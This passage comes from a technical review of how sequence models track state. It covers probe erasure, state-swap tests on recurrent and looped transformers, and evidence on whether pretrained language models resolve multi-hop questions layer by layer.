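which is zero only if w points along d. A fitted probe usually doesn't, because it tilts away from directions in which the vectors vary for unrelated reasons. With d = (1, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), the difference left over is (-0.12, 0.16). Its length is 0.2, about a seventh of the original 1.41. A new probe can use larger weights to compensate, as long as there is little other variation in that direction.

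Unlike a probe, the network's later layers can't be refitted after a deletion, so deleting a direction can harm the model even if the state is still readable. In Jiang's four-layer parity transformers, deleting the probe direction reduced accuracy by about 32 per cent but did not erase the parity. Deleting any of 200 random directions with a similar amount of variation had almost no effect. A large loss in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses the direction, but a small loss shows very little unless a refitted probe is used to check whether the state is still readable.

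### Erasing until nothing is left

Removing a state properly can take repeated deletions. Iterative nullspace projection fits a probe, deletes all the directions it uses, fits a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. In each round, a parity probe uses one direction, and a probe for the six states of S_3 uses up to five, because only the differences between its six scores affect the prediction.

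The more directions the procedure deletes, the more it damages the network in general. Jiang therefore also deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and expressed the damage as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that it lost:

(clean accuracy - accuracy after deletion) / (clean accuracy - chance)

The table gives this loss in per cent for four-layer models with vectors of 128 numbers, averaged over four training runs.

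| Model | Task | Loss after erasing the state | Loss after deleting a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Parity | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Transformer | S_3 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Transformer | Bracket depth | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Mamba | Parity | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | S_3 | 97.4 | 1.0 |
| Mamba | Bracket depth | 69.9 | 30.7 |

Losing 96.8 per cent of its above-chance accuracy would take an S_3 model from 93 per cent accuracy to about 19, close to the chance level of 17. The result for bracket depth is much less clear, because erasing depth removed most of the layer's dimensions, and removing that many at random also does serious harm. The figure for Mamba on parity has a spread of 40 points between runs.

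For S_3, the contrast between 96.8 and 3.9 per cent leaves little doubt that the transformer needs the information that the procedure removed. But Jiang erased it at the first layer where the state was about as readable as it ever became. In the S_3 transformer that was the fourth and last layer, followed only by the normalisation and the linear output stage. If no linear probe can recover the state from that layer, the output stage can hardly extract it either, so a loss near 100 per cent was almost inevitable. The experiment confirms that the erasure works and that the model answers from this representation, but it does not test whether the model uses one prefix state to compute another.

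Erasing a state until a linear probe can no longer detect it may not remove all information about that state. In one case, Jiang's procedure reduced the probe's accuracy to chance without reducing the model's accuracy. The state may have survived in a form that no linear probe can read, just as a linear probe cannot read the exclusive-or of two bits from the bits themselves.

The method also becomes harder to apply in larger models, which evidently spread the state over many directions. In Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, with vectors of 768 numbers, Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions, but only four of 16 runs reached chance. For Pythia on parity, the erasure reduced the average probe accuracy from 98.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the model lost 71 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, with a spread of 35 points across four runs. Erasing a random subspace removed 2.4 per cent.

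### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

If the probe found the layer where the model does the computation, deleting the probe direction should reduce accuracy most at the layer where probe accuracy is highest. Jiang tested this on pretrained models fine-tuned for each task, deleting a single direction at one layer at a time. Losses are again given as shares of above-chance accuracy.

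| Model and task | Most readable layer | Probe accuracy there (%) | Loss there (%) | Most fragile layer | Loss there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 12 of 12 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 8 of 12 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M, bracket depth | 23 of 24 | 98.8 | 3.8 | 10 of 24 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 24 of 24 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 20 of 24 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-160M, S_3 | 12 of 12 | 63.0 | 1.7 | 12 of 12 | 1.7 |

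On bracket depth, in all three models, the probe was most accurate at one layer and deleting its direction did the most damage at another. In Mamba, the loss from deletion fell from 46.3 to 0.7 per cent over the last four layers while the probe became more accurate. The largest losses varied by about 20 points between runs, so their exact sizes are unreliable, and deleting a single direction has the weakness already described. On S_3, the probe was most accurate and deletion did the most damage at the same layer, the last, but the loss there was only 1.7 per cent. Deleting all five directions of the S_3 probe did no more damage than deleting five random directions at ten of Pythia's 12 layers, and the largest loss at any layer was 4.2 per cent.

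Without an erasure, the S_3 figures can't show that Pythia hardly uses the states that the probe reads. The results for Mamba on parity show why. Deleting the probe direction reduced that model's performance by no more than 0.2 per cent at any layer. But when Jiang copied the whole vector at the second-last layer from a clean run into a corrupted one, at the position where the answer was due, it recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference between the two runs. So the vector held nearly everything the model needed for its answer, even though deleting the probe direction had almost no effect.

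The first version of Jiang's preprint, titled *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, reported that deleting a direction in the middle layers of Pythia-160M cut accuracy on bracket depth by roughly 81 per cent, and that pretrained Mamba had no comparably fragile layer. In the revised version, Pythia's largest loss is 30 per cent and Mamba's is larger. Jiang attributes the earlier conclusion about Mamba to a technical error, fitting the probe on one set of vectors and applying the deletion to another. A related mistake is to fit the probe on standardised activations, where each number is divided by its typical spread, and then delete the probe's direction without converting it back to the original scale.

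The revision also treats S_3 differently. In the first version, deleting one direction reduced the four-layer transformer's accuracy by only 4.5 per cent on sequences of 120 actions, and Jiang considered the test uninformative for that task. Accuracy at that length was only 42.1 per cent before the deletion, so it had little room to fall. The first version also explained the differences between tasks by the kind of computation each requires. Jiang later used this idea to predict the results on three new tasks, fixing the criteria in advance. None of the predictions held for both architectures, and the revision drops that explanation.

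The revised preprint has a single author, and most of its results come from four training runs per model, which often vary widely. The refit check does not depend on those results. Anyone who deletes a direction can run it, and the algebra explains why it so often fails.

Deleting one probe direction may have no effect even if the model needs the representation, so this result doesn't show that the representation is unused. If the model fails when the state is erased completely, it needs the state but may not have computed it recurrently. Jiang's S_3 transformer, for example, needs its state representation to answer, but it could have computed those states with the constant-depth algorithm, which keeps no running state.

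Moving the erasure to an earlier layer and measuring its effect at other positions would be more relevant to recurrence, but would not establish it. Under the associative rule, erasing s_3 at position 3 after layer 2 ruins the answer at position 7, because position 7 takes s_3 from there. The model needs a stored prefix state even though it doesn't update its state step by step.

### The state-swap test

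Evidence for recurrence has to show that the model takes the previous state as an input and applies the current action to it. The state-swap test checks this by giving the model a different previous state:

1. Choose a sequence and a position t, and find a donor sequence with a different prefix state s_(t-1).
2. Run the model on the original sequence and, after layer l, overwrite the vector at position t-1 with the donor's vector from the same position and layer.
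3. Check whether the output at position t is the donor's s_(t-1) times the original a_t.
4. Keep the donor's vector in place, change the actions before position t-1 in the original sequence, and check that the output at position t stays the same.

The donor should have the same action at position t-1 as the original sequence. The residual stream may still contain that action, and a model that recomputes its states could read it there. If the donor's action differed, the output could change even if the model didn't use the state.

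In the eight-action example with t = 4, the original sequence has s_3 = 231 and a_4 = 231. The donor sequence begins with 231, 123, 123 and 213, so it has the same action a_3 = 213 but a different state, s_3 = 132. If the model applies a_4 to the donor's state, the output at position 4 changes from 312 to 213. The table gives the outputs from position 4 onward under three rules, with the swap made as soon as position 3 has its prefix state.

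| Rule | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, no swap | 312 | 213 | 132 | 312 |
| Sequential, swap after layer 3 | 213 | 312 | 231 | 213 |
| Associative, swap after layer 2 | 312 | 213 | 132 | 213 |
| Each position multiplies its own actions, swap after layer 3 | 312 | 213 | 132 | 312 |

In the sequential model, the new state passes from position to position and every later output follows from it. In the associative model, positions 4 to 6 take their prefix states from positions 0 to 2, so the swap does not affect them. Position 7 does use s_3, and its output matches that of the sequential model, so the final answer alone cannot distinguish the two. The output at position 4 distinguishes them, because beyond position 1 the associative rule never takes s_(t-1) from the neighbouring position. The rule in which each position does its own multiplying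 passes the state probe as well as the sequential one does, but the swap has no effect on it. The swap also has no effect on the constant-depth algorithm once position 3 has added up its totals.

In a strictly sequential model, position 4 reads s_3 in layer 4, so swapping s_3 after layer 4 is too late to affect position 4. The experimenter therefore has to try the swap at every layer except the last.

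A model that tracks state step by step could still fail the test at the next position if it applies several updates per layer. With three updates per layer, for example, position t might combine s_(t-3) with the last three actions and never use s_(t-1). The experimenter can therefore also swap the state k positions back and check whether the output at t is the donor's state times the last k actions. For a step-by-step model, some small k should pass this check at every sequence length. Under the associative rule, the smallest k that passes is always more than half of t, so it grows with the sequence.

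Changing the older actions can reveal that a model is only partly recurrent. Suppose a model carries the rotation count of an S_3 state from position to position but counts the parity separately from the inputs. If the donor's state always has the same parity as the original, every swap succeeds and the model seems to rely on the stored state alone. But changing a_0 from an odd permutation to an even one changes the output at position t, even though the stored state stays the same. Using donors of both parities would also reveal the separate parity count.

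Another useful control is to overwrite the vector with one from a donor that has the same state but different earlier actions. This should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, either later layers use something in the vector besides the state, or the overwriting itself disturbs the network.

A swap that has no effect at any layer is harder to interpret. The model may recompute its states, or it may read the previous state from a copy at another position, as could have happened in the experiment by Grant and colleagues. Swapping in vectors from the same donor at several neighbouring positions can catch some of these copies, if the vectors all encode the same new state. The test also needs a case where it is known to succeed, such as a recurrent network, which must pass everything through a stored state.

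## Trying the tests on recurrent networks and looped transformers

None of the transformers that Li and colleagues examined showed the straight-line pattern of the sequential algorithm. Either these transformers don't update the state one step per layer, or they do and the tests miss it. Separating these explanations requires a positive control, a model that certainly updates its state step by step. If a test fails to detect sequential updates in that model, a negative result on a transformer means little.

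A recurrent network has to compute each state from a stored one, so it can serve as a control for the state-swap test, which replaces a stored state and checks whether later outputs change. It is a poor control for the layer-by-layer tests because it updates its state from one token to the next, inside a single layer. A state probe on the second layer of a two-layer network should therefore succeed at all 100 positions, which looks like the constant-depth algorithm when plotted by layer. The layer-by-layer tests need a control that updates its state in successive layers, or in successive repetitions of the same layers.

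### Swapping the state of a recurrent network

Zhang and Li swapped states in recurrent networks trained on A_5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. They used three LSTMs and three GRUs, two common types of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as the transformers that stayed at chance on this group. All six reached near-perfect accuracy, though one later lost it. On the way, each went through a stage of about one-third accuracy, when it could identify the places of two particular objects. Those two places leave three possible even arrangements of the other objects. Three more GRUs, trained at a higher learning rate, never exceeded about 3.5 per cent.

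This partial state suits step-by-step updating. Suppose object A is in second place and B in fifth, and the next action is 23145. A moves to third place and B stays, so the network needs only the two places and the action. Merging blocks of actions doesn't work with equally partial summaries. A block's summary would contain the destinations of whatever stood in first and second place, but an earlier block may have moved A to fourth place, and the summary wouldn't include where A goes from there.

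Zhang and Li prove that if summaries of any two blocks can be merged, the summaries must form quotient classes, the kind they had found in transformers. In 7,430 evaluations of five transformers during training on S_5, they found no partial states that can't be merged. A partial state that can't be merged therefore suggests sequential updating, but doesn't prove it, because a model could merge complete window products and keep only a partial prefix state.

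For the swap, they averaged a layer's state vectors within each of the 20 classes and found the few directions along which the averages differed most. Four networks needed three directions and two LSTMs needed seven, out of 510 numbers in a GRU's vector and 884 in an LSTM's. They then replaced the recipient's vector r with

r' = r + (d - r)P

where d is the donor's vector and P keeps only the chosen directions. The swap took place at position 50, and the network then read the recipient's remaining 50 actions. If the donor has A in first place and B in fourth, the action 23145 should now lead to A in second place and B in fourth.

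The predictions matched the donor's class, updated by the recipient's actions, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the time over those 50 positions. Replacing the layer's whole vector raised this by at most 2.5 points. When Zhang and Li replaced everything except the chosen directions, the predictions matched the recipient's class 89.1 to 99.9 per cent of the time. In two networks they also inserted random vectors of matching length or scrambled vectors, and agreement with the donor fell to 4 to 6.5 per cent, about the 5 per cent expected by chance.

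The swap works only if it copies enough of the state. In the two LSTMs with seven directions, the state had a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. Copying either part alone gave at most 21 per cent agreement with the donor, while copying both gave over 99 per cent. Copying along directions from linear probes fitted to standardised activations also sometimes had little effect, even though the probes predicted the class accurately.

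These results show that a swap can detect a carried state, even an incomplete one, and that its effect can last for 50 updates. The architecture already guarantees that the networks are recurrent, so the results aren't evidence of that. They come from only six networks, each sampled at three moments of the partial stage, and Zhang and Li chose the rule for selecting directions after looking at the data. The test may not work as well on a transformer, which can read an old state from copies at several positions.

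The experiment also only partly explains the update. In the networks with three directions, the 20 class averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each action rotated the solid onto itself. Individual vectors followed these rotations less closely, with relative squared errors of 1.6 to 8.5 per cent, compared with at most 0.23 per cent for the averages.

### Repeating the same layers

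A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives two examples. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times, while Huginn repeats a block of four layers between two opening and two closing layers that run once. Each repetition, called an iteration, updates every position in the sequence.

Sharing layers removes one obstacle to the sequential algorithm because the network has to learn the update rule only once. A parallel solution is still possible, since one version of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also repeats the same layers.

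*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that feeds its final output at each token into the processing of the next one. The name can also mislead, because the model's recurrence runs across tokens, as in an LSTM. It is therefore another control for the state-swap test. Its accuracy depends on frequent feedback. On S_5 sequences of 64 swaps, accuracy fell from 100 to 19.6 per cent when the feedback came once every four tokens, and to near chance without feedback.

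### One action per iteration by training

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, present progress-aligned recurrence, a training method that specifies what each iteration should achieve. Their main model starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. It runs the first eight layers once, repeats the middle eight, and uses the last eight to read off an answer after any iteration. For a problem with d moves, the training loss is

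the sum over iterations k of the error in predicting the state after min(k, d) moves

After each iteration, the model also rescales every vector to the size it had after the first iteration. Without such a correction, small changes in size could add up over hundreds of iterations.

Wang and colleagues trained models on sequences of at most 32 moves, each of which swapped two of five objects or did nothing. They then ran the models on longer sequences, with one iteration per move. The table gives the share of sequences on which a model placed all five objects correctly. Chance is 0.8 per cent.

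| Model | 256 moves (%) | 512 moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress-aligned recurrence | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | 97.3 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary eight-layer transformer | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B writing out each state | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 95.5 per cent at 16 times the training length is an average over six runs with a spread of 11 points. In a simpler version that asked for the contents of one box, larger Qwen2.5 models trained on up to 16 moves averaged only 58 to 81 per cent at 256 moves, although the best run at each size was perfect.

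On 512 moves, the answer read from the model matched the final state only around iteration 512. It was at chance before that and wrong again a few iterations later. A doubling rule could have finished after nine iterations. The readings up to iteration 32 are weak evidence about how the model computes, because they reflect the training target. Correct answers in the other 480 iterations, which are outside the training range, are much better evidence that the model reuses one update rule. The repeated layers receive no iteration number, so the stored vectors must contain whatever distinguishes iteration 400 from iteration 399.

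This makes the model a good candidate for a positive control, but Wang and colleagues' evidence is mainly about accuracy and training. A state swap would test the carried state directly.

The training target mattered as much as the loop. In the simpler task, models trained to give the final answer at every iteration worked only up to about twice the training length, as did models trained on the correct intermediate states without rescaling the vectors.

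The results also depended on the starting model. On A_5, Wang and colleagues first trained one model to handle up to 16 moves in a single pass, then applied their method to it. The resulting model worked only up to 1.4 times the training length, while models that started from the ordinary pretrained network reached 16 times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first model kept its one-pass solution and never learned the step.

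### More iterations than actions

Looped transformers behave differently when training doesn't specify what each iteration should do. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. The models ran as many iterations as there were swaps, but the loss covered only the final arrangement. Jung and colleagues state that this schedule doesn't assume each iteration handles one swap.

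A looped model that repeated a single layer was right on 90.6 per cent of sequences of 11 to 19 swaps, against 28.1 per cent for an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about as much computation during training. On 20 to 40 swaps, the looped model fell to 4.6 per cent and the ordinary one to zero. A larger looped model, which repeated a block of four wider layers, reached 35.1 per cent, but no model did better than chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

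Jung and colleagues then gave one trained model extra iterations. If each iteration applied exactly one swap, the answer would be complete when the number of iterations equalled the number of swaps, and further iterations could at best preserve it. On 20 to 40 swaps, the accuracy was:

| Iterations per swap | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy (%) | 20.0 | 29.4 | 29.2 | 28.0 | 24.4 |

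Extra iterations helped, and accuracy declined only slowly even at three times the usual number. In progress-aligned models, by contrast, a few extra iterations make the answer wrong. Jung and colleagues interpret their result as the model gradually refining an estimate of the final arrangement. This interpretation fits the accuracy data better than a strict rule of one iteration per swap.

The evidence for refinement is still thin. The table comes from a single training run, and the study includes no probes or patches. A sequential model that fell behind on long inputs, for example by advancing 0.8 swaps per iteration, would also gain from 1.25 iterations per swap. Reading the model's answer halfway through its iterations would help distinguish the two explanations. A sequential model should give the arrangement after roughly the first half of the swaps, while a refining model should give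 a rough version of the final arrangement.

Other looped models do advance step by step, but at varying rates. For their path-following task, Sesodia and colleagues trained a model that repeated four layers eight times. The nodes on a four-step path became readable one after another, and the answer was readable by layer 16, the end of the fourth iteration. The number of steps per iteration depended on how many iterations the model had available. An ordinary 32-layer transformer also advanced step by step, though unevenly, when they added training losses at three intermediate layers.

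Repeated layers therefore don't guarantee a sequential algorithm, and a staircase of readable states doesn't require repeated layers.

### Replacing the layer index with an iteration index

The state-swap test has worked on looped transformers too. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two kinds on a task much like following one cup through a series of shuffles, with a loss on the final answer only. The two differed in how they organised the computation:

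- One kept the current state at the answer position and fetched one action per iteration. After a swap, the next state was the original sequence's next action applied to the donor's state, with high accuracy even beyond the training length.
- The other built up states along the sequence, with each state appearing at the position of its action. On 14-step problems, a swap at position 5 changed the state at position 6 as predicted in 90.6 per cent of cases and the final answer in 73.4 per cent.

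Prefix patching would give a misleading result for the first arrangement. If the experimenter corrupts a_0, copying position 0 before the first iteration restores the answer. After that iteration, the answer position already holds the effect of a_0, so only a patch that includes the answer position works. The plot would have the L-shape of the constant-depth algorithm, although the model applies one action at a time.

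Corrupting a later action distinguishes sequential tracking from the constant-depth algorithm. If the model applies a_0 in iteration 1 and a_4 in iteration 5, and a_4 is corrupted, copying the clean activation at the answer position alone should restore the correct answer only from iteration 5 onwards. Under the constant-depth algorithm, the copy starts to work at the same layer for almost every corrupted action.

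The table shows how to adapt each test. A looped model with blocks of L layers reaches layer l of iteration k after (k - 1)L + l layers in total.

| Test | Recurrent network | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by position, for the state and its class | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reliable length against depth | Uninformative, since updates need no extra layers | Vary the iterations and keep the block fixed |
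| State and window probes | Follow the state across tokens | Fit a probe after each iteration, including at the answer position |
| Prefix and middle-action patching | Follow the effect across tokens | Patch after each iteration |
| State swap | Replace the stored vectors at one token | Replace them at one position after one iteration |

A sweep should report block size and iteration count separately, because models with the same total depth can differ in whether they solve the task. Sesodia and colleagues compared models that all ran 32 layers in total. At the same learning rate, repeating four layers eight times solved the task in all five runs, while repeating 16 layers twice never solved it.

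In a state swap, the donor's vector should come from the same iteration as the vector it replaces. A swap with an older vector could fail even though the model carries its state from step to step. In Liang and colleagues' second kind of model, a state that had gone through extra iterations was still readable 96.9 per cent of the time, but the model could hardly use it. A score for the correct next step fell from 0.650 with a newly computed state to 0.038 with the older one. Adding a single direction to the older vector raised the score to 0.698.

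## Applying the tests to pretrained language models

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the task, the training signal and the number of layers. With a pretrained language model they usually choose only the prompt, so they can't run a depth sweep. Comparing models from the same family doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because they also differ in width and training. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, while the one with 14 billion has 48. Researchers instead keep the model fixed, make the problem longer and look for signs that the model uses more layers.

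The prompt also describes the state in words, and the question often comes last. The model then processes "move the apple to Box 1" before the question specifies which box to describe, so it must either track every box or leave the tracking until the question appears. It may also be able to answer without tracking the state, if the answer appears in the prompt or if the question's subject and its answer often occurred together in the training data.

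### The box task

Tang and colleagues studied three pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 operations and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Each operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object or moves one to another box. Suppose the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. If the operations put the watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1, the answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

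Tang and colleagues first tested whether the models track all the boxes as they read. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last word of the prompt, with one probe for each of 100 possible objects. One set of probes predicted which box held the object, if any, and another predicted only whether the object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects mentioned in the prompt, where chance is about 0.12. The probes for the queried box came close to 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

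The second set of probes is weaker than the figure of 0.9 suggests, because a probe that always answers "absent" would be right about 86 per cent of the time if every box held equally many objects. Recall and precision are more informative. The probes identified 63 per cent of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57 per cent of the objects they placed there were correct. Tang and colleagues also trained similar probes on the box numbers inside the operation phrases, to read that box's contents so far, and these reached only 29 per cent recall and 13 per cent precision. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of a box only after the question has named it.

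The probes inside the operation phrases read only the last layer, whose output no later position can use, so they could have missed a state that the model carries forward in its middle layers. Another set of probes at the same tokens was trained to predict the status of every object and box mentioned so far. These also scored near chance, which makes a hidden running state less likely.

### Two hypotheses about layers

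The model could still apply the operations on the queried box one at a time, in successive layers at the last word. If so, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers than its final state. Tang and colleagues compared this with a parallel hypothesis, in which the model combines all the operations at about the same depth. Under that hypothesis, probes for earlier states should still have some success, because a single operation leaves a box's contents much the same. But they should be less accurate than the probe for the final state, and should succeed at around the same layers.

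The results fit the parallel hypothesis. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, probe accuracy for earlier states did not peak in earlier layers, whether few or many operations affected the queried box. This is good evidence that the models don't apply one operation per layer at the last word, but it doesn't identify their method. The associative algorithm, for instance, would also fit these results, because under it the last position goes straight from a window product to the final state without ever holding the earlier ones.

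The models also often answered incorrectly with the prompt used for probing. CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents in 5 per cent of cases after one operation on the queried box, and in no more than 23 per cent after any number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 29 per cent of cases after one operation, but in 91 per cent when the prompt included two worked examples. Tang and colleagues probed for earlier states only in cases that the model answered correctly, but their results may still not apply to prompts with which the model is reliable.

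### Predicting errors from the mechanism

Tang and colleagues then examined how the models handle removals. Adding a removal phrase to the prompt made most of the mentioned objects more likely as answers, but the removed object gained less than the others. This happened even when the phrase was about a different box from the one queried. In the original data, no two boxes hold the same kind of object, so a model that suppresses the removed object for every box still answers correctly.

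Probes could tell from early-layer activations whether an object had been removed from a box, and they were more accurate at the box number than at the object's name. But when Tang and colleagues erased the directions that the probes used, only erasing them at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, so the model did not use the signal at the box number for removal.

If the tag is attached to the object and not to the object in a particular box, the model should make certain errors that the original data can't reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations:

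| Situation | Wrongly drops the object, CodeLlama-13B (%) | Wrongly drops the object, Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one and asks about the other | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes an object, puts it into another box and asks about that box | 62 | 1 |

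Erasing the tag restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of the errors in the first two situations. In the third, it worked for 24 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's errors and 50 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, but Llama-3.1-70B made so few errors there that its figure is based on a handful of prompts.

The third situation depends on the order of the operations, and the larger model almost always got it right, so the model must use something besides a tag that doesn't depend on order. The erasures do not show what that is.

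### Why the permutation results differ

Li and colleagues found that prefix states became readable at later positions in deeper layers, while Tang and colleagues found no such pattern. Neither group found that the model made one update per layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the text, because the answer appears in the prompt and each operation names the object it affects.

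The structure of the box task supports this explanation. Every operation names the object it moves, so an object's location depends only on the last phrase that mentions it. If the apple moves to Box 1, then to Box 4 and then to Box 2, a model needs only the third phrase. It can look up the latest mention of each object without composing operations, and the number of sequential lookups doesn't grow with the number of operations. In the cup example, "swap the first and second places" names no cup, so a model can't tell from the last instruction where cup A ends up unless it knows where the cup was before.

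Tang and colleagues did not test the explanation, and the two studies differ in other ways. Li and colleagues trained their models on the task and asked for the state after every action, whereas Tang and colleagues used models trained on general text and asked about one box at the end. Any of these differences could make a running state unnecessary.

An experimenter could vary the wording of the operations and the position of the question separately in the same model. Replacing "move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" with "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1" would remove the object's name from the operation. Putting the question first would let the model follow a single box from the start. If earlier states became readable in earlier layers after the change in wording but not after the change in question position, the wording would be the likely cause.

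### Questions with several steps

Some questions do require one result before the next step can begin. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this example: "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The model must recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result, here 86, a bridge. Latent multi-hop reasoning means answering such a question immediately, without writing down the bridge.

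Current models can do this only over short chains. On Redwood Research's questions, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of those with two hops and 34 per cent of those with three, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow five or six hops when looking up entries. *ImplicitHop* (2026) put the facts in the prompt under invented names, among 16 decoy chains. Its three main models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, were at least 94 per cent accurate on up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29 per cent and the other two were at chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was 37 to 64 per cent at two hops and no more than 12 per cent at four or more, although they knew every fact.

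We can infer little about depth from these limits. On another task in *ImplicitHop*, the same models named a neighbour of a given node in a graph 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a node two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent. The number of layers was the same in both tasks, so something other than depth must have caused at least the earlier failure. Training also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained transformers with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then asked them to follow one link in the prompt before retrieving a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

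### Do the hops appear in order?

A sequential model should find the bridge in an earlier layer than the answer, and several studies report that pattern. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, describes transformers as carrying out an internal chain of thought across their layers. In one study it covers, intermediate results appeared in the middle layers and influenced the final answer. *Back Attention* (2025) argues that a model may fail if it resolves the first hop too late, because the remaining layers may not hold the knowledge needed for the second. Letting lower layers read the output of higher ones raised accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models.

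Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-Order Inversion* that most of this evidence comes from two-hop questions or artificial data. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, and kept only those for which the model knew each individual fact and gave the right final answer. To read a vector, they copied it into a placeholder in a second prompt, let the model continue, and checked which names it produced. The table gives the average layer at which a name first appeared.

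| Hops | Llama 3: first bridge, at the question's subject | Llama 3: answer, at the last word | GPT-J: first bridge, at the question's subject | GPT-J: answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared in Llama 3 before the first bridge, which contradicts a strict hop-by-hop account. GPT-J did not show this reversal in this comparison, though only 42 four-hop questions met the selection rule for that model. At the last word itself, the answer to three- and four-hop questions appeared several layers before the first bridge in both models.

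*Layer-Order Inversion* attributes this to early, broad recall of related facts, from which later attention layers select the answer. But an early answer could also come from a memorised link between the subject and the answer. The study keeps only questions that the model answers correctly, which does not rule out such links and may favour them. It also averages the first layer at which each name appears, and readings from the earliest layers are noisy. The result is therefore better evidence that a bridge need not appear before the answer than that the model combines four facts in parallel.

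Tests can reduce the role of memorised links by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training data, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) instead fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Success at the second task shows that a model composed the facts, but not in which layers.

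### Do longer chains use more layers?

Another approach measures how much each layer contributes, without looking for particular intermediate results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured the effect on later computation. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the tokens that followed. To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

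d = (sum of l × e_l) / (sum of e_l)

The score did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE questions or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. Linear maps trained to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter one worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the deeper model spreads out similar computations instead of adding steps.

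The depth score is a weak test of sequential tracking. Going from two hops to four would add only two layers if the model resolves one hop per layer, or one round if it follows a doubling rule. With 20 examples per level, the score could easily miss a change that small in an 80-layer model, though it would detect a model that used ten layers for each hop. The score also counts only a layer's effect on later tokens, so it could miss a chain of steps at the token that produces the answer.

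In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures is the layer at which the network switches from erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening it. This layer stayed at a fairly stable fraction of the total depth, and they concluded that the models did not use more layers for harder tasks. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more layers either.

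Their figures do not rule out small changes in depth between tasks. In the 14-billion-parameter models, the switch came at layers 26 to 27 on a test of everyday language understanding and at layers 30 to 32 on school and competition mathematics. A few extra layers are a small share of 48, but at one step per layer they could be several more steps. The measures are too unstable to show whether they are. In one model, another measure gave an effective depth of layer 1 on school mathematics and layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

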